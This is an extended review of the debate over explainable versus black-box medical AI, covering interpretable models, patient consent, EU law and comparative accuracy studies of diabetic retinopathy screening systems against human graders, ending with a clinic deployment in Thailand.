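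Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to data on 14,199 of the patients with a newer kind of readable model. It computes a risk score as

score = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. Each extra point in the score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Doctors can inspect each curve and set any they distrust to zero without changing the others. The asthma pattern appeared again in this model. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, patterns that had gone unnoticed in the original project. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method.

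London replies that the asthma prediction was correct. The model estimated the risk of death under the care that patients actually received, and for asthma patients that risk was low. It could not have estimated anyone's risk without treatment from these data, because every patient's outcome reflected the care they got. London adds that if the records had shown who went to intensive care, even a simple system would have learned how dangerous it is for an asthma patient to go without it. The fault therefore lay in the intended use. Caruana (2022) now says something similar in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calling the unrepaired model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

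London is right about where the fault lay, but that doesn't explain how the researchers would have found it. They knew what they wanted the model for, and their test data looked suitable. They discovered the mismatch because somebody read a rule. The kind of prospective trial London recommends would probably have exposed it too, though perhaps only after doctors had sent some asthma patients home.

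People sometimes draw too much from this case. The researchers found the asthma pattern in a readable model trained on the same data and inferred that the neural networks had learned it too, but they did not look inside the networks to check. A hospital could likewise use a readable model to find problems in its data, correct them, and then rely on a more accurate black box. The risk is that the black box has also learned patterns too subtle for the readable model to show. Retinal networks are less prone to the asthma error because graders assign the label from the photograph itself, so nothing doctors do afterwards can change it.

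### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Caruana and colleagues lost no accuracy by using a readable model, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this is common. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get interpretability, and argues that they should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

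The claim is strongest for structured data, such as tables with columns for age and blood pressure. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. The machine learning algorithm CORELS found a model with three rules that does about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, the chance that a form with 130 answers contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

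CORELS arrives at so short a list by searching for the rules that minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

When λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers error by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, which Rudin gives as one reason developers use black boxes. Another is that a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

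Rudin also thinks that interpretability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained far more by reading the results and correcting errors they found in the data. Rudin therefore wants to shift the burden of proof. One proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of the interpretable alternatives.

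Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, answer with a point about optimisation. The interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so

lowest error among all models ≤ lowest error among interpretable models.

Requiring interpretability can therefore never improve the best possible model, and may make it worse. This does little to weaken Rudin's position, because the two sides of the inequality may be equal, as Rudin believes they often are. The inequality also concerns the best models that could exist, while a hospital chooses among the models that developers have built.

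Images are a more serious difficulty because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so there is no obvious short list of rules for classifying a photograph. Rudin therefore makes a narrower claim about images, that developers can build some forms of interpretability into a vision model without losing accuracy. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) considers two versions of this idea in medicine. The strong version relies on simple models such as decision trees, while the moderate one adds readable components to a deep network. Grote thinks decision trees are unlikely to be an equal substitute where a deep network performs very well on a clinical task, so the moderate version is more promising.

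Grote's example is a network for mammograms that Barnett and others, including Rudin, published in 2021. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and the network learned typical examples of each kind of edge from these images. It classifies a new lesion by comparing it with those examples. A radiologist can look at the same comparison and disagree with it. The radiologists in the study had an AUC of 0.91, and the network's was about 0.84. It is unclear how an unconstrained network would have scored, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making the network interpretable.

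Simplicity does not guarantee understanding either. Grote cites research in which people overlooked glitches even in simple models because they had too much information to take in. It is also hard to distinguish an inherently interpretable network from a post hoc explanation. Developers can build a map of the important image regions into the last layers of a network or add it afterwards, and Grote asks whether the built-in map is more faithful or robust.

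Grote nevertheless favours interpretable design. Many top-scoring models owe part of their score to quirks of the benchmark data, and a constrained model may score lower on that data but hold up better in a new hospital. Even if a real accuracy gap remained, Grote would choose a model whose behaviour people understand over one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. Grote presents this as a value judgement, but it also assumes that the interpretable model is more stable, which would need to be tested.

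### What clinicians do with the output

In most of medicine, a person decides how to act on a system's output. The philosophers Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that this makes a system's accuracy a poor guide to its effect on patients' health. An output helps a patient only if somebody acts on it correctly, and people tend to reject algorithms they find opaque, even ones they have seen perform well. Experts are especially likely to do this, as are people who have seen the algorithm make a small mistake.

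In an invented example, a black box detects 97 of every 100 patients with a disease, and an interpretable system detects 92. Clinicians act on 80% of the black box's warnings and 95% of the interpretable system's. The black box then leads to treatment for about 78 patients, and the interpretable system for about 87. If the real figures are similar, a blanket preference for accuracy leads to more deaths, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard turn London's charge of "lethal prejudice" back on those who hold that preference. They add that accuracy isn't always what clinicians want most. In one set of interviews, some pathologists saw a tool's role as pointing out suspicious areas for them to judge, which didn't require it to be very accurate.

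Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that even if the clinicians' distrust is irrational, designers still have a reason to accommodate it, since a system can't help anyone if it isn't used. That is sound practical advice, but it may not last. Distrust can fade as people get used to a system, and a design that gave up accuracy to accommodate it would still be less accurate.

Clinicians may also trust a system too much. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point to automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a decision support system is. They leave open whether transparency might protect clinicians against it. Blackman and Veerapen are more doubtful, and cite a 2024 study in which radiologists struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones.

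London's own conditions largely answer the human-use argument. A prospective trial that measures patients' health will capture the effects of warnings that clinicians ignore and mistakes that they accept. If the interpretable system produces better outcomes, the trial will show that, and nobody needs a general principle about explanation. The argument does establish that results from stored photographs aren't enough to choose between two systems that people will use differently. It applies less to autonomous screening, where no grader can overrule the result, although patients still have to believe the result enough to attend the eye clinic.

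### From a justified belief to a justified decision

A different kind of argument holds that patients would be owed reasons even if every system were accurate and every clinician used it perfectly. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and others have proposed making "explicability" a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Blackman and Veerapen describe Floridi and London as the figureheads of the two camps.

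Responding to Durán and Jongsma, Véliz and colleagues argue that accuracy might not be enough. They grant for the sake of argument that a reliable black box can justify a doctor's belief that a patient has cancer, but this belief alone does not justify giving chemotherapy. That decision also depends on moral considerations, including how the patient weighs a longer life against months of sickness. Durán and Jongsma accept this distinction between justifying a belief and justifying a treatment.

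Véliz and colleagues go further and argue that in medicine the two kinds of justification are hard to separate. A diagnostic system may contain assumptions about what counts as a normal body. If a black box recommends a particular course of chemotherapy, neither doctor nor patient can find out whether the recommendation depends on a view about how much pain is tolerable or how much longevity matters, so they might follow a value judgement without knowing it.

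A defender of black boxes can reply that patients here need to know the value judgements, not how the network calculates. In retinal screening, the main value judgement is the choice of threshold. A service can publish that it accepts six extra false alarms to find one more case, and patients can object to that without understanding the network's weights. This works because the network's task is narrow. A system that recommends treatments could learn value judgements from thousands of past decisions, and the service would then have no single number to publish.

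Véliz and colleagues also note a difference that the comparison with drugs tends to hide. How aspirin works is a natural fact, while how an algorithm works depends on the people who build it. In 1920, nobody could have told patients how aspirin relieves pain. A company that sells a black box may have been able to build an interpretable model instead, and if Rudin is right, this is often the case. Patients have a stronger claim to an explanation when someone could easily have provided one.

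Finally, Véliz and colleagues argue that some errors could go unnoticed. If a system learns to associate living near a toxic factory with severe cancer, it will overestimate the danger after the factory closes, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have done any harm. Since the patients recover, nobody can see that the operations were unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials could reveal this. False alarms in retinal screening are easier to discover, because an ophthalmologist examines the eye before treating it.

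### Consent, appeals and responsibility

The duty to give reasons is most often linked to informed consent. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that once AI systems surpass doctors, doctors will be obliged, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with the systems'. If the systems are black boxes, doctors will pass on verdicts that neither they nor their patients can discuss. Grote mentions Bjerring and Busch among those who fear that this would bring back paternalism.

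Blackman and Veerapen answer that medicine has never required this much for consent. Doctors treat idiopathic conditions, whose cause is unknown, and sometimes diagnose by ruling out the alternatives. By one estimate, up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Nobody argues that these patients cannot consent to treatment, so Blackman and Veerapen suspect a double standard. The comparison is persuasive about what a patient needs to know to choose, but it doesn't address the point about aspirin, because in an idiopathic illness nobody is withholding or neglecting an explanation that could exist. Grote takes a middle position, arguing that patients should learn how the system works in general, from a consent form or their doctor, but that asking them to interpret charts of what influenced the model would only burden them.

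People have a stronger claim to an explanation when they want to contest a decision. *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Rodríguez et al., 2022) argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI allocates medical resources. Someone who doesn't get a kidney can't challenge the ranking without knowing what it was based on. No later test can show who should have come first, whereas other people can check a diagnosis against the evidence.

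Responsibility for errors is less settled. *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms* asks whether the clinician or the data scientist should be responsible for a computer's misdiagnosis, and notes that policymakers who faced similar questions elsewhere reached no clear consensus. The advocates of explanation whom Blackman and Veerapen review think that black boxes put clinicians in an impossible position, because clinicians are liable both if they follow a wrong output they could not assess and if they reject an output that gave no reasoning they could dispute.

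Blackman and Veerapen reply that the law judges whether a clinician reached a decision in a reasonable way. They compare a black box to a clinical guideline. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors use them sensibly by weighing them against what else they know about the patient. This reply assumes that a clinician is involved and has other information. In autonomous screening neither is true, so responsibility has to fall on the service or the manufacturer. An explanation might help them find the cause of an error, but they don't need one to agree on who pays for it.

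The 2023 editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises an article in which Pierce and others argue that accuracy is a sufficient basis for everyday clinical decisions. But they think the most compelling reason to want causal explanations is that these could improve the care of future patients.

### What EU law gives a patient

European law turns part of the moral claim into a legal right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people against decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then the person can ask for human review and contest the decision.

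Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR also contains a right to an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen report the critics' objection that the crucial wording appears only in the recitals, which are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this disagreement in February 2025, in a case about credit scoring. It ruled that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. The ruling partly answers Rudin's complaint that the law doesn't say whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model, but it doesn't require anyone to use an interpretable model.

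Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act creates an explicit right to explanation. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article covers only the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for emergency triage or to decide who is eligible for public healthcare. Software that grades retinal photographs normally counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, so the right doesn't normally extend to it.

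The EU also amended the Act's timetable in the summer of 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the main deadline for Annex III systems moved to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will not apply until August 2028. Since Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, it can have little practical effect before December 2027. Raposo (2026), who criticizes the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that the EU has only gained time.

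The transparency duties in Article 50 were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026. They mainly require companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and to label AI-generated content, so they would rarely help a patient whose photograph a technician sends to a grading network. The Act's high-risk rules will require developers to describe a system's accuracy and limits to the hospital that uses it, but the patient has no right to that description.

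At the end of 2026, a patient in the EU who wants to know why a network gave a particular retinal grade has to rely mainly on the GDPR. The patient's claim is strongest when no person has read the photograph. England's screening programme is outside the EU, so the AI Act gives its patients no right to an explanation.

### What reviewers make of the debate

Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 and found 34 papers that argued for or against the need for explainable clinical AI. The papers span six years and show neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Freyer and others also found no definitive agreement in a 2024 systematic review.

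Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments so far do not show that explanation is necessary when a clinician weighs a system's output along with other evidence. They complain that many authors discuss black boxes as if these systems always decided alone. They accept the critics' case against black boxes that do decide alone, because they think procedural fairness and European fundamental rights rule them out.

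That exception matters a great deal for retinal screening, where the largest savings come from removing the grader. The objection is that patients could neither understand the decision nor appeal against it. A service could meet much of this objection without explaining the network, by having a human grader read the photograph whenever a patient asks. The grader would record reasons on a form, and anyone could check them. But this would mainly help people whom the system flags, because those it wrongly clears usually have no symptoms and so no reason to appeal.

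## Whether the systems read retinal images better than people

The argument from accuracy is easiest to accept when the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. In Hinton's example, patients who choose the AI surgeon get no explanation but have a better chance of a cure. If the human surgeon's cure rate were the same, patients would need another reason to choose the AI, such as a shorter wait.

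Superhuman accuracy here means higher accuracy than qualified people achieve on the same photographs, scored against a reference standard independent of both the system and the people. Johnson credits Google's 2016 network with "slightly superhuman performance" in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, a page from the research group AI Impacts. Johnson's benchmark is the average of 14 ophthalmologists from three studies, who had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%. The earliest algorithm on the page, from 1996, had a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 83.5%, and another reached 97% and 59% in 2013. Both found more disease than the ophthalmologists but raised far more false alarms, a trade-off anyone can make by lowering the threshold for calling an image diseased.

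A system therefore clearly beats a reader only if it does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The setting Johnson quotes for Google's network, with 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity, narrowly fails this test because its specificity is below 95%. The network's stricter setting, with 90.3% and 98.1%, passes. But the comparison is rough, because some of the 14 ophthalmologists had read different photographs, for which different panels set the standard.

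### Google's 2016 study

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) built a network using 128,175 photographs, which they paid 54 American ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade. Each photograph got three to seven grades. They then tested the network on 9,963 photographs from American screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals. Eight ophthalmologists graded the American test set and seven graded the French one, and a photograph counted as referable if at least half of its graders judged it referable. The AUC was 0.991 on the American photographs and 0.990 on the French ones. On the French photographs, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 98.5% at one setting, and 96.1% and 93.9% at the other.

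On the day of publication, Peng and Gulshan (2016), in *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*, described the network as "on-par" with ophthalmologists. They gave it a combined score for sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, against a median of 0.91 for the eight ophthalmologists. (The harmonic mean of 97.5% and 93.4% is 0.95.)

Other results in the study favour the network more strongly. All eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of the photographs that the majority judged referable. Their average agreement was 77.7% on referable photographs and 97.4% on the rest. If agreement here means siding with the majority, a typical member of the panel had a sensitivity of about 78% and a specificity of about 97%, both lower than the network's at its stricter setting.

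The reference standard, however, was not independent of either side. Each ophthalmologist's vote helped decide the correct answer, an advantage the network did not have. For example, if three of the other seven ophthalmologists called a photograph referable, the eighth decided the outcome. If the eighth agreed, the photograph had four votes out of eight and counted as referable; if the eighth disagreed, it had only three and did not. Either way, the eighth ophthalmologist was counted as correct.

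The network had an advantage of its own, because the eight came from the group of 54 whose grades had trained it. It could have learned that group's habits, including any mistakes its members shared. Training on several opinions per photograph also teaches a network something close to the consensus, so it can match a panel's majority better than most individual members do by avoiding their occasional mistakes. That would benefit a patient whose result otherwise depends on one tired reader, but it wouldn't show that the network can find disease that ophthalmologists overlook. Gulshan and colleagues warn that the network may do less well on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss, and they call for a test against experts who had no part in building it.

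The headline figures also exclude 1,158 American photographs that were not fully gradable. When Gulshan and colleagues included these and counted an unreadable photograph as a reason for referral, sensitivity at the more sensitive setting was still 96.7%, but specificity fell from 93.4% to 84.0%.

### The first system allowed to work alone

Two years later, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, reported a trial of IDx-DR, a system meant to decide without anyone reading the photographs. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten American primary care clinics. Clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training, and within seconds the software flagged any picture too poor to use.

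For the reference standard, certified photographers took a second set of pictures in stereo, covering more than twice as much of the retina. They also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded this second set. They had much better material than the system did, so the standard was demanding.

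Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had swelling at the macula or more than mild retinopathy, and the system detected 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. It detected all 16 people with proliferative disease. The 25 people it missed had retinopathy at the mildest level that counted, swelling at the macula, or both.

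The trial's targets were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. The sensitivity result is less secure than the specificity result because its 95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, extends below the target. Another 40 people had no completed reference grading. If all 40 had counted against the system, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, partly because of this trial. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Three systems for diabetic retinopathy now have FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician's 2026 review, *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. EyeArt, another of the three, obtained clearance in 2020 with a reported sensitivity of 95.5%.

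To meet what Abràmoff and colleagues call "superiority endpoints", IDx-DR only had to exceed fixed thresholds that they had discussed with the FDA. No doctor or grader read the same photographs for comparison. Instead, they cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looked into patients' eyes through a lens and found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease, judged by the same severity scale. These figures suggest that IDx-DR detects more disease than an ophthalmologist does in an ordinary eye examination. But the ophthalmologists examined different patients, and sensitivity without specificity isn't enough to determine who was more accurate. The figures also don't show how well the same doctors would have read photographs.

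In the trial, OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people. Working from photographs, the reading centre's specialists recognised it in only six of them, while the system flagged 16. This does not show that the system detects swelling better than specialists, because it reports only whether a person has more than mild disease. It may have flagged many of the 16 because of bleeding or fatty deposits elsewhere in the retina, without detecting the swelling.

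IDx-DR is also less opaque than Google's network. Its developers trained separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and fatty deposits, which are the signs a human grader looks for, and another algorithm combines their outputs into a result. The first authorisation is therefore a weak precedent for accepting a fully opaque system on its test results alone.

### Seven systems on American veterans' photographs

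Neither study scored people and machines on the same photographs against an independent standard. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) came much closer. It tested seven systems from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans screened in Seattle or Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. All the systems had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere. Lee and colleagues agreed to identify the systems only by letter to persuade companies to take part, but 18 of the 23 companies they approached did not complete the study.

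Optometrists and ophthalmologists employed by the veterans' health service had already graded the photographs. The service refers anyone with retinopathy, even if mild, or with ungradable photographs. Measured against the original grades, the seven systems had sensitivities between 51.0% and 85.9% and specificities between 60.4% and 83.7%. Every disagreement with the original grades counts as an error by the system, so these figures can't show that a system is better than the original readers.

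Lee and colleagues scored both the original readers and the systems against new grades for the photographs from 735 visits. Two retina specialists and a general ophthalmologist assigned these grades without seeing the original ones, and a retina specialist settled their disagreements. The original readers had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%.

No system beat the readers on both sensitivity and specificity. System G came closest to equalling them, with a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 81.3%, and the difference could have been due to chance. Systems E and F found more disease than the readers, each with a sensitivity of 92.7%, but raised more false alarms. System A raised fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 90.0%, but missed more disease. The other three were worse than the readers on at least one measure and better on neither. Each system gave only a yes or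 a no, so nobody could check whether E or F would still have found more disease at a threshold that matched the readers' specificity.

The results by severity were more worrying. Among gradable photographs, the readers missed only mild cases, where a single microaneurysm counts as disease. Systems E, F and G were about as sensitive as the readers for moderate or worse disease, but A, B and C were significantly less sensitive. System A missed 25.6% of proliferative cases, so patients could go blind if a clinic relied on it.

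The human readers missed no advanced disease in this test, so no system could have shown higher sensitivity than theirs. Their true sensitivity is probably below 100%, however. System A's miss rate is consistent with 11 misses in 43 proliferative cases, and a reader who catches all 43 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

Photograph quality also mattered. In Atlanta, extensively trained staff dilated every patient's pupils and retook poor photographs, and graders could not grade 2.5% of visits. In Seattle, where dilation was not routine, the figure was 16.2%. The systems did better overall on the Atlanta photographs. A comparison between systems and people therefore applies only to photographs of similar quality.

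### Eight systems in north-east London

Rudnicka and colleagues ran a larger test in one of England's biggest screening centres and identified the systems by name. They used 1.2 million images from 202,886 consecutive screening visits in 2021 and 2022. Eight of the 25 invited companies took part. The companies had never used these images for training and could not see the human grades. The reference standard was the final human grade for the worse eye, and 24,479 visits had referable disease.

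A system's result counted as positive if the system reported any retinopathy or could not assess the photographs. Under the proposed arrangement, a person would then grade only the positive sets. The table gives the percentage of visits with a positive result for people with each grade of disease, for people with no visible retinopathy or maculopathy, and for everyone. Its last two rows give the primary graders' sensitivity.

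| System or reader | Any referable disease | R2 (pre-proliferative) | R3 (proliferative) | No visible disease | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| EyeArt | 98.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 26.4 | 48.5 |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 50.6 | 64.9 |
| OphtAI | 89.8 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 13.2 | 34.1 |
| DRISTi | 87.2 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 38.9 | 49.8 |
| Remidio | 87.0 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 8.6 | 28.3 |
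| MONA | 84.2 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 4.3 | 22.8 |
| Retmarker | 83.7 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 18.2 | 32.7 |
| Primary graders, disease of any kind recorded | – | 99.4 | 98.4 | – | – |
| Primary graders, referable disease recorded | – | 95.4 | 95.8 | – | – |

All eight systems detected nearly everyone with advanced disease. They differed far more on early retinopathy with damage at the macula, which made up about three-quarters of the referable cases. Sensitivity for that group ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%, which explains most of the spread in the column for referable disease.

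The systems that missed the fewest cases also tended to flag the most healthy people. A person reads the flagged photographs next, so a false alarm uses up time the software was meant to save, but it doesn't send anyone to hospital. Retinal Physician applies the figures to the 2.2 million people England screens each year. Graders would have about 1.7 million fewer people to check with the system that flagged the fewest, and about 572,000 fewer with the one that flagged the most.

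Most of the missed cases were not urgent. Among 18,887 people with referable disease and good eyesight, Rudnicka and colleagues found that each system missed between 5 and 24 who needed an urgent hospital referral for retinopathy, and between 6 and 56 who needed a less urgent one. Most of the others it missed were due for new photographs within six months.

### The London graders' own figures

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the eight systems did as well as primary graders or better on pre-proliferative and proliferative disease. That conclusion depends on which of two figures one uses for the graders. The graders recorded 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, and every system equalled or beat that. But a system got credit for reporting any retinopathy, even if it did not indicate that the case was serious. The comparable figure for the graders is 98.4%, the share of proliferative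 cases in which they recorded any disease. This is also the figure that matters in practice, since in England any recorded disease leads to a second reading.

In that comparison, five of the eight systems were less sensitive than the graders for proliferative disease, and five were less sensitive for pre-proliferative disease. Only NEC and EyeArt were more sensitive than the graders for both. Of the 1,978 visits with proliferative disease, the graders recorded no disease in about 32. NEC missed about 10, EyeArt about 12 and OphtAI about 83.

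The reference standard, however, favours the graders, because senior graders re-read only a tenth of the sets that primary graders call clear. Suppose primary graders overlook disease in 100 sets. Senior graders will see about ten of these and correct them. The other 90 will keep "clear" as their reference grade. The study would then count ten mistakes by the graders instead of 100. If a system flagged all 100 sets, the study would count ten correct detections and 90 false alarms. Graders could also see the patient's age and eyesight test results, while the systems had only the photographs. When Rudnicka and colleagues added a rule that flagged anyone with eyesight of 6/12 or worse, the lowest sensitivity for referable disease rose from about 84% to 87%.

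So the true gap between the best systems and the primary graders may be wider than the table shows. But the main comparison covers only sensitivity for advanced grades of disease. A program that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100%, and NEC flagged more than six in ten people with no visible disease. EyeArt's lead is more impressive because it flagged only about a quarter of such people. We can't call either system a better reader than the graders without knowing how often the graders record disease in healthy eyes.

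The programme's minimum standard for graders, 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease, is a rough benchmark for the systems. Six of the eight meet the sensitivity requirement, two (MONA and Remidio) meet the specificity requirement, and only Remidio meets both, at 87.0% and 80.9%. The comparison is harsh on the systems because the study used settings meant to detect any retinopathy, so a correct report of mild disease counts as a false alarm. Six of the eight have another approved setting for more severe disease, which produces fewer false alarms but detects less of the referable disease.

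Rudnicka and colleagues cite earlier research in which human graders missed 2–4% of all cases of referable disease. NEC missed 1.3% and EyeArt missed 1.8%, slightly better than the human graders. Eyecheckup AI missed 4.2%, about the same as the graders, and the other five systems missed between 10% and 16%.

### Ethnicity, age and deprivation

An average can hide poor results for particular groups. The amount of pigment in the retina varies between ethnic groups and affects how photographs look, so a network trained mainly on White patients might fail on others. London was a good place to check for this because about 39% of the visits were by south Asian people, 32% by White people and 17% by Black people, and the centre serves one of the most deprived areas in the country. Rudnicka and colleagues made the study large enough to compare the three groups on proliferative disease, the rarest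 grade.

For pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, with no systematic difference by ethnicity, sex or level of deprivation. The human graders' results also varied, with 94.1% of proliferative cases recorded as referable among White people and 97.6% among Black people.

Differences were larger for referable disease as a whole, and their direction depended on the system. DRISTi's sensitivity was 91.0% for White people and 83.9% for Black people, but it also flagged 54.4% of White people who had no referable disease, compared with 37.8% of Black people. It behaved as if it had a lower threshold for White people. EyeArt had a higher false alarm rate for Black people, flagging 48.1% of those without referable disease compared with 35.8% of White people, though its sensitivity was almost the same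 for both groups. A health service therefore can't assume that one system's record on fairness applies to another.

Age affected sensitivity more than ethnicity did. MONA detected 90.2% of referable disease in people under 30 but 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. For OphtAI the figures were 97.3% and 85.2%. DRISTi was an exception, with its lowest sensitivity, 79.4%, in people under 30. Rudnicka and colleagues think the lower sensitivity in older people is probably due to poor photographs, because older people more often have cataracts and small pupils. In a larger set of records from two London centres, covering 2014 to 2022, primary graders also did worse with older patients, recording 99.4% of active proliferative cases as referable among the youngest patients but 91.7% among those aged 75 or over.

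### Where the word "superhuman" fits

The London study used stored photographs, but *Real-world prospective validation and economic evaluation of deep learning-based diabetic retinopathy detection* (Ran, Ding and colleagues, 2025) pooled 47 studies that tested systems prospectively in real screening settings. The pooled AUC was 0.974 for sight-threatening disease, 0.965 for any retinopathy and 0.959 for referable disease. The result for referable disease is very good, though below the 0.991 that Google's network reached on its American test set in 2016. Accuracy for referable disease depended on factors including region, pupil dilation, image quality control and the reference standard.

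These figures support the claim that deep learning systems are accurate, but they don't compare them with people. In the studies that do, the answer changes with the system, the grade of disease and the reader:

- For proliferative and pre-proliferative disease, NEC and EyeArt were more sensitive than London's primary graders. "Superhuman sensitivity" is a fair description of that result, as long as nobody takes it to cover false alarms.
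- For referable disease, Google's 2016 network probably agreed with a panel of ophthalmologists more often than a typical member of the panel did. It reproduced the experts' consensus more reliably than one expert could, but the experts had helped to train it.
- For more than mild disease, IDx-DR probably finds more than an ophthalmologist who looks into the eye through a lens. The evidence for this comes from separate studies.
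- Against the veterans' optometrists and ophthalmologists, none of the seven systems earned the word. One was about as good as the readers, and the best systems only equalled them on moderate or worse disease.

No system in these studies has met the full definition of reading images better than people, which requires fewer misses and no more false alarms than qualified readers on the same photographs, judged by an independent standard. Newer versions may meet it. The makers of EyeArt (Eyenuk), OphtAI and Retmarker took part in both head-to-head studies, but Lee and colleagues hid the systems' names, so outsiders can't tell how much any of the three had improved between the two studies.

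The best systems are about as accurate as the people who now do the work, and some of the others are worse. The case for the black box in retinal screening therefore can't rest on Hinton's example, where the machine is plainly better. London's argument still holds, since it requires only that a system be proven accurate for its task, but the benefit to patients then has to come mostly from cheaper, faster and wider screening. That benefit can be large, because Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. For someone who would otherwise go unexamined, the alternative to a system that finds 87% of the disease is no examination.

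## What happened when the systems entered clinics

Tests on stored photographs can't show whether a system brings more people into screening or gets them treated sooner. Researchers have studied several systems in working clinics, and the first detailed report, from Thailand, was discouraging.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses at local clinics photograph patients' retinas and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results can take up to ten weeks. Google's network could in principle give a result within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed screening and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that tried the network.

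The clinics needed help grading retinopathy. Most nurses told Beede and colleagues that they felt comfortable judging whether a patient had the disease but didn't know how to judge its severity, which determines whether the patient is referred.

The system often gave no grade. In the first six months the clinics submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 21% of them as too poor to assess. Lighting was much of the problem, because the camera needs a wide pupil, pupils widen in the dark, and only two of the eleven clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The system also rejected images for a little blur or one dark area, even if the rest of the image would have supported a confident grade.

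Rejecting poor images protects the accuracy of the grades the network does give. But a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when the eye looked healthy to them in the photograph, and they lost time trying to take a better one.

Slow internet connections caused further delays, because staff had to upload each image to a remote server. An upload could take 60 to 90 seconds, so the queue grew. When the connection at one clinic failed for two hours, staff screened about 100 people that day instead of 200.

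Referral was a burden for patients, who could lose a day's work and have to travel a long way to the hospital. Nurses at some clinics discouraged people from joining the study because they feared it would cause needless hardship.

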